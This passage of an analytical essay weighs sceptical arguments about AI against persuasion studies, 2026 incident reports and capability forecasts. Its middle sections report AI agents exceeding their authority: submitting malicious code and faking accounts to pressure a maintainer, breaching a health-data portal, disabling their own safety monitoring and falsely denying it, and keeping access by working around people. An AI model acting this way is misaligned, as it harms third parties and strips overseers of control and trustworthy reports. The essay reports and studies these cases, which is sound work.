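*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives some evidence for Landgrebe and Smith. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them but still cannot model the worm's behaviour. So emulating a human brain may well be out of reach for a long time. But the reviewer finds the book's premises too "leaky" to support its strong conclusions, partly because nobody knows how much of what the brain does is necessary for intelligence.

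The reviewer then suggests that the argument from complexity might count against safety. People often build things they do not understand, and if nobody can predict how a complex system will behave, it may be impossible to guarantee formally that an intelligent machine is safe. Landgrebe and Smith promise AI without fear in their book, so this is a serious problem for them. They can answer that computers are not complex systems in their sense, because computers follow fixed rules. But a language model runs on fixed rules too, and developers can train one without foreseeing what the finished network will do.

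### Conversation as a test, and as a hazard

The step about language was easier to defend when machines conversed badly. Landgrebe and Smith predicted failures such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or failing to understand a pun. By 2023, Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably gave appropriate responses in conversations taken as a whole, though he did not think it understood what it was saying. *Your Book Review* described syntax as mastered, semantics as on the way, and *pragmatics*, the use of context to work out what a speaker means, as uncertain.

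Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can collect every conversation, but a network that can combine familiar parts, as the small networks of Redhardt and colleagues did, does not need an example of every combination.

Landgrebe and Smith could accept that holding long, sensible conversations on almost any subject counts as mastering language, but then AGI exists by their own standard and their proof has failed. They could instead say that it doesn't count because mastery requires understanding, but then machines without mastery can do much of what the book said they never would. The second option is more plausible, but it makes mastery of language a poor guide to what a machine can do to people.

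Persuasion shows this most clearly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the better evidence, because people are less likely to give money out of politeness than to say they have changed their minds.

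The need to persuade people is one of the obstacles in the Singularity argument, and this result makes it look much smaller, even if the others remain. Persuasion is also a hazard in itself, because a system can do it without using tools or hacking into anything. It only has to answer what the other person says, and it can argue for any cause someone gives it. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so it can reach far more people than a canvasser who talks to one household at a time.

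Language skill doesn't give a machine unlimited influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The demonstrated danger therefore comes mainly from open argument, which people can at least recognize as an attempt to persuade them.

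### Malfunction or misalignment

Safety researchers call a system *misaligned* if it acts against what people intended. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* objects that the word suggests intention, whereas a language model either carries out the ends that people give it or malfunctions. It argues that experiments reporting "scheming" or "blackmail" merely relabel a malfunction as misalignment, and that the dramatic names describe only the content of the output. The paper adds that such experiments are possible only because the model cannot choose otherwise, so the test environment determines what it does.

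Several incidents in 2026 let us check how much depends on the label. On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of cyber skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorized action by AI agents against real people and organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found such behaviour in ten. It counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

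In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI replayed the scenario in a further investigation, published in October (AISI, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about harm did not reliably predict its behavior.

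Some of OpenAI's own incidents happened during more ordinary work. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two other cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no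 satisfying explanation.

All of this could be malfunction. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. The intentions are those of the people who build and use the model, so a researcher can call Mythos 5 misaligned without claiming that it wanted anything. The objection is fairer when applied to headlines about models that have gone rogue.

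The word "malfunction" can also mislead. A faulty brake stops working, and a second brake usually protects against that. Mythos 5, however, took a series of competent steps towards an end, including steps to overcome a person's resistance. Whether or not such an agent has intentions, anyone who wants to prevent a repeat has to expect that it may find another route when one is closed.

The point about the environment is partly right. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it conceded that these choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. But if a model's surroundings determine its actions, similar surroundings should produce similar actions elsewhere. And if the model could not have chosen otherwise, nothing inside it would have restrained it.

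These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI published cases without saying how many tasks its agents completed without incident. Rates also differ between models. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and if both counts cover the same set of runs, the other models did so in one of 79. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so the improvement may not fully carry over to ordinary use. An earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four advanced models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research.

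A few cases are still enough to refute the claim that a system without human-like creativity will do only what people ask. They also change what institutions have to prepare for. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from people who deliberately misuse agents.

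### What a sceptic can still defend

Someone can accept Landgrebe and Smith's proof and still reject their reassurance. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland agrees that AGI is impossible but doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, citing the politicians of the past decade. He worries about propaganda, surveillance and people who lose skills because they rely on machines. A machine can cause an accident without having intelligence or aims. In 1995, the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* sailed on a wrong course for thirty hours and hit a sandbar because its satellite antenna had come out of position and the crew trusted the navigation system.

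Landgrebe and Smith allow for such dangers more than their title suggests. They quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who thinks the more likely danger is software that is not smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on human institutions. They also propose renaming "AI ethics" the "ethics of human uses of AI". But Fjelland complains that their discussion of how AI will change the world takes up little more than half a page and mentions only lost jobs, which they expect new occupations to replace.

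A sceptic's strongest remaining argument is that machines cannot form aims of their own. None of the 2026 incidents shows an agent forming an aim unconnected to any task or training. Fjelland recalls Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which a robot with an oversized brain announces, "I wish to be the master of others". If the sceptic is right, such stories lose most of their support, as does the fear that a chatbot might spontaneously come to hate people, which the Wolfram Institute's essay also argued against.

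The arguments for risk from misuse and accidents keep their support. In misuse, people supply the aim. The reduction in risk is also limited under Bengio's formula for the probability of catastrophe, because its middle factor combines two routes to disaster. If the route through an AI's own wrong goals had a probability of 0.1 and the other route 0.2, the factor would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Removing the first route entirely would lower it to 0.2.

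Some scenarios of lost control would also remain possible. An agent can adopt subgoals that nobody assigned, such as keeping access to a computer it needs to finish its assigned task, and may then work around people who try to stop it. A sceptic can rightly reply that borrowed aims are often easier to end, because they lapse when the task is over or when people stop running the program. This is much less reassuring when the task has no end date, or when the agent has weakened the monitoring people rely on to know when to stop it, as OpenAI's agents did in two cases.

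## What the debate implies for capability forecasts

On a weaker version of premise 4, machines without real thought may one day have dangerous abilities but will not have them soon. A sceptic can accept everything in the incident reports of 2026 and still believe this. Because it is a forecast, its defenders need either a good record of predictions or a reason, missed by other forecasters, to expect slow progress.

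### Scoring the sceptics' predictions

Chomsky and colleagues made few explicit forecasts in 2023, but several of their claims rule out results that people could later check for. Heninger forecast more deliberately, listing in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* six achievements that would be surprising from a neural network by 2050, while admitting that similar predictions by others had failed.

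| Prediction | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Chomsky and colleagues | Failed |
| Programs learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Chomsky and colleagues | Failed for the languages tested |
| Programs cannot tell the possible from the impossible | Chomsky and colleagues | Failed in mathematics |
| Programs need far more data than a child | Chomsky and colleagues | Held |
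| Developers will keep struggling to make programs both creative and morally acceptable | Chomsky and colleagues | Held |
| Programs like ChatGPT cannot bring about real understanding | Chomsky and colleagues | Forbids no observation |
| Narrowly trained networks will not make six particular inventions | Heninger | Not yet due |
| Neural networks only recombine ideas | Heninger | Forbids almost no observation |

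The failed prediction about the John sentence is the least damaging, because Chomsky and colleagues wrote only that programs "may well" misread it. They did not hedge their claims about impossible languages or about telling the possible from the impossible.

The claim about data has held up well. Even the small models that did best in the BabyLM challenge needed hundreds of passes through their training text. The claim about morality has also held up, though it was made about chatbots that insult people or refuse to take a position. The agents that invented false identities or weakened their own monitoring in 2026 failed in a different way, but their behavior shows that developers still struggle to keep capable programs within moral limits. This correct prediction is a reason to worry more about AI.

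No result could refute some of the essay's other claims. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". AlphaFold2's predictions of protein shapes were good enough to earn a Nobel Prize, so "dubious" was wrong at least in that case. But no result could show that "superficial" is wrong, because they class even successful prediction as pseudoscience if it comes without explanation. The claim that the dawn of machine minds "is not yet breaking" cannot be refuted either, because it has no date or threshold.

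### Inventions and recombinations

Heninger's list of predictions has a date, which makes it a better forecast than most. Heninger predicted that a language model trained on a single language would not invent a new one, that an image classifier that matches words to images would not invent grammar, and that an image model never trained on text would not invent writing. Heninger also predicted that a model trained on photographs and naturalistic art would not invent cubism, that a system that fits classical physics to data would not invent quantum mechanics, and that a prover of theorems in Euclidean geometry would not invent hyperbolic geometry.

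The restrictions on training make these fair tests of invention, since a model that had read about cubism could copy it. The restrictions also exclude nearly every model that companies sell. Even English text collections usually contain some French, which Heninger notes a researcher would have to remove. All six predictions could therefore remain unrefuted in 2050 because nobody had built a model that met the restrictions, whatever other AI systems could do by then. The predictions are about creativity, so they are of little use for forecasting how soon AI will be able to do a chemist's job.

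The general claim behind the list is that neural networks only recombine what they receive. Heninger discusses the example of chess programs, which advance the pawn on the edge of the board more often than grandmasters used to. Grandmasters then learned the strategy from the programs. Heninger counts the strategy as a recombination of chess moves, found by searching many sequences, and not as a new strategic idea. By that standard, every proof is a recombination of axioms and rules of inference, so no mathematical result could count against the claim.

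Heninger sees this problem and replies that some sets are too large to search. The best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977, Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children with 40 pupils, and by 1983 it had 400. The teachers knew no sign language, but by 1986 the children had invented one with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by searching through all possible gestures.

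This shows that the children did not search blindly. But the AI agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof could not have searched blindly either, because there were far too many candidate proofs. Both searches needed some bias toward promising candidates, and a nativist would say the children had such a bias. Heninger's conclusion that neural networks can search "large, but not extremely large sets" now looks too pessimistic, at least in mathematics.

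### How far a test result should move a forecast

Suppose that a forecaster is choosing between two hypotheses. On the *fast* hypothesis, AI will do most remote professional work as well as people by 2035. On the *slow* hypothesis, it will not do so before 2050. A language model then fails a test of deeply nested sentences. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

P(fast | failure) / P(slow | failure) = [P(fast) / P(slow)] × [P(failure | fast) / P(failure | slow)].

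The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The forecaster starts each time with a 50% probability of fast progress.

| Result | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | New odds, fast to slow | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model fails | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |
| This year's model passes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Every model still fails four years later | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 to 1 | 14% |

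The first failure hardly matters, because the forecaster expected it under both hypotheses. Even someone who believes in fast progress does not think today's models can already do everything. A pass is more informative because it was unlikely on either view, but only half as likely on the slow one. A failure that lasts for years is strong evidence for slow progress, since fast progress should have removed it.

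Many small failures can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent failures that each multiplied the odds of fast progress by 0.89 would lower its probability from 50% to about 24%. If all ten came from the same weakness in the same model, they would lower it little more than one failure would.

A model's failure is weaker evidence about the pace of progress if someone searched for it. A critic who keeps trying new prompts until a model makes a mistake will almost certainly find one whether progress is fast or slow, so the published failure barely changes the odds between those two hypotheses. This applies to many of the strange sentences that circulate online as proof that a model understands nothing. It applies less to studies such as Dentella's, which fixed a set of questions and reported all the answers.

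The example also assumes that the ability to handle nested sentences is relevant to professional work. A forecaster who thinks an agent could write software or run a fraud without that ability should consider the failure almost equally likely under both hypotheses. The result should then barely change their capability forecast, even though such tests can be excellent evidence about grammar.

### Mistaking a stage for a limit

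A common mistake in this debate is to treat a limitation of current language models, or of current research on them, as a limitation in principle. Futrell and Mahowald call this the *As Good As It Gets Assumption*.

Futrell and Mahowald give the example of a neural network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in the 1980s to form the past tense of English verbs. The network represented each word as an unordered set of "Wickelphones", small groups of neighbouring sounds. In a famous 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked this choice. They were right that it was a poor one, and nobody building a language model would make it today. Their criticism applied only to that network, but many readers took it to show that neural networks could not handle language.

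A forecaster who makes this assumption treats a failure observed once as though it had lasted for years. In the illustration above, the forecaster would go straight to 14% when the evidence justified only 47%. Researchers who did this with SCAN in 2017, when the best network scored 1.2% on the held-out verb "jump", would have been badly wrong by 2023, when Lake and Baroni's training method raised the score above 99%. On COGS, much of the apparent limit disappeared when researchers trained the models for longer.

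It would also be a mistake to assume that every limitation will go away. In 2026, nine years after the SCAN test appeared, models with billions of parameters still failed on its longer sequences when researchers trained them in the usual ways. Yet researchers had solved the same problem in 2022 with a suitable prompt. So a forecaster needs to know more than that a weakness has persisted. Developers can change the training, the prompt, the tools and the design, and a weakness is likely to slow them down only if it survives all of these changes or if the fix costs too much. Futrell and Mahowald leave room for such limits, saying it would be informative if some structures turned out to be unlearnable from the amount of data a human gets.

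### Data efficiency

The linguistic argument that bears most directly on forecasts is that models learn from far more data than children do. If models need thousands of times as much data as people, they should improve quickly where data is plentiful and slowly where it is scarce. Robotics, languages with few speakers, and skills that nobody writes down should lag. There is already some evidence for this in language. Futrell and Mahowald accept reports that models do worse in languages such as Icelandic, though they add that engineers have also put more work into English.

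A stronger version of the argument holds that developers will run out of useful text and progress will stall everywhere. OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss* is evidence about this claim. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty for its predictions on text it has not trained on. Loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it correlates well with how models seem to perform in practice.

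In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so better prediction is the key to progress in AI. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% (e^(−0.99)) for GPT-3.5 to about 47% (e^(−0.76)) for that model.

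METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

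The acceleration may not last. In a forum comment (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The record fits this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the slow rate before 2026 partly reflects a stall. Mowshowitz also notes that the test collection is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort the comparison. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

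Even a catch-up counts against the claim that a shortage of text had already stopped progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) added Anthropic's curve in December, and that curve also falls over time. But neither curve shows that models have become more efficient with data. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, not against the amount of data or computing power, and loss can fall because a company uses more of both. OpenAI also measured loss on computer code, which is plentiful, so the result is consistent with a sceptic's expectation that models will lag where data is scarce.

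In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the causes of progress in small models. They trained combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy questions. They report that better data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Progress that depends so heavily on data could stall once developers have collected and filtered all available text, unless text written by models can replace it. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect a stall, and they think careful filtering may matter less for large models. Their result still supports the sceptics' view that forecasters should watch data most closely.

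However, pretraining is only part of how models improve. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did for the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, progress would continue at about half the rate even if prediction stopped getting better.

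In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, so developers need fewer examples written by people, but they need a way to score the attempts. Proofs and programs are easy to score, while advice to a grieving customer is hard to score. Progress may therefore be limited more by a lack of reliable scoring than by a lack of text. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides tentative evidence for this. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which was based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

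Inefficient learning may also slow AI less than it would slow a person, for two reasons. First, a company can train a model once and then copy it. Llama 2 learned from about 20,000 times as much text as a 13-year-old has heard, but if a company ran 100,000 copies, the training text per copy would be only a fifth of what the child heard. Second, a model that learned slowly in training can learn quickly afterward. Lake and Baroni's network needed 100,000 practice puzzles, but could then work out a new grammar from 14 examples. Neither point helps where there is not enough data to train on, as with a disease that has affected only thirty people. A learner as efficient as a child would have an advantage in such cases.

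### Uneven reliability

Linguistic sceptics have also been right that language models fail where people do not. This matters for forecasts because a job usually requires many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result.

*Humanity's First Exam* found that current models score lower on easy questions when they must answer correctly every time a question is repeated. An employer who needs the same task done correctly every day cares more about this consistency than about average accuracy on a single try.

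Small random errors could cause the drop, even without a separate weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row on about 86% of questions.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is closer to what employers care about. It measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When it was introduced, the best agent scored 2.5%.

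The 2.5% score is for agents that companies have since replaced, so treating it as proof that fluent models cannot do real work would be a case of the As Good As It Gets Assumption. A single low score is also not enough to predict how soon agents will become worth using.

A rough calculation shows when agents with such scores would save employers money. Suppose a client gives every project to an AI agent first, checks the result, and pays a person to redo it if it is not good enough. If a person's work costs 1, checking costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost is c + (1 − p), leaving aside the price of the agent. The client saves money only if c is less than p. At a success rate of 2.5%, checking would have to cost less than a fortieth of what the person charges, which is rarely possible, but at 40% it could cost up to two fifths. Agents can therefore become useful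 quite suddenly, while they are still much less reliable than people.

Checking can take a lot of effort, though, and automatic checks miss a lot. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a March study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Forecasters who rely on such benchmarks will overestimate how useful agents are when they work without human feedback.

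Unreliability is less reassuring when someone wants to cause harm. A hacker whose agent succeeds in only 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 60 attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. A hospital would switch off an agent with the same success rate. Forecasts of when AI will replace careful professionals can therefore be much later than forecasts of when it will help attackers, and evidence of erratic behaviour justifies a later date only for replacing professionals.

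### How forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

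Todd, like the experts, underestimated AI progress. Todd's March 2025 article argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused it of repeating company leaders' hype. It predicted that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model answers, and the programs that turn models into agents. So far they have, but the article's figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 proved too low.

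Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month up to superintelligence. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%, at which a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. If progress continued at 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected further slowdowns from computing power and staff, before counting any help from AI itself.

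Todd's comparison covers only eighteen months, and all the forecasts in it concerned the same boom, so it is closer to one large surprise than to dozens of separate ones. It is still a reason to be wary of forecasts of slow progress whose reasoning the boom has already tested. Chomsky and colleagues are not among those who did badly in such comparisons, but only because they never gave a numerical forecast that anyone could score.

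### How the sceptics could still be right about the pace

Progress could level off. METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that this trend is exponential and argue for a curve that flattens. The two curves are very hard to tell apart early on. If growth follows a standard S-shaped curve, an exponential that matches its early growth is only about 1% too high when the quantity reaches 1% of its eventual maximum, but is twice the actual value at the halfway point. Ge and colleagues published in February 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results. Those results do not rule out a flattening, but it would have to come later than a reader might have guessed in February.

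The recent acceleration could also consist of gains that each company can make only once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), a pseudonymous writer on AI points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but the best models overall never sped up by a factor of four. On this view, each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the pattern does not show that AI is accelerating its own development. If so, a forecaster who expected a series of such speedups would greatly overestimate future progress.

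Progress could also be slow for reasons closer to what linguists have argued. Text written by models might be a poor substitute for human text. Reinforcement learning might run out of tasks that a computer can score. Models might keep solving the problems people give them but not find new concepts, an ability Heninger doubts they have.

Slow progress alone would not show that the linguistic argument was right, because a shortage of chips or investors would also slow AI, probably in every subject at once. If the sceptics are right about the cause, the slowdown should be uneven. Models would keep improving at code and mathematics but improve little in fields with few examples and no automatic scoring. Larger models would also need as much data as smaller ones to learn a new kind of task. Researchers could look for this pattern now by recording how many examples each new generation of models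 needs to learn a skill missing from its training data. If that number fell steadily towards what a person needs, the sceptics would lose their best reason for expecting a delay.
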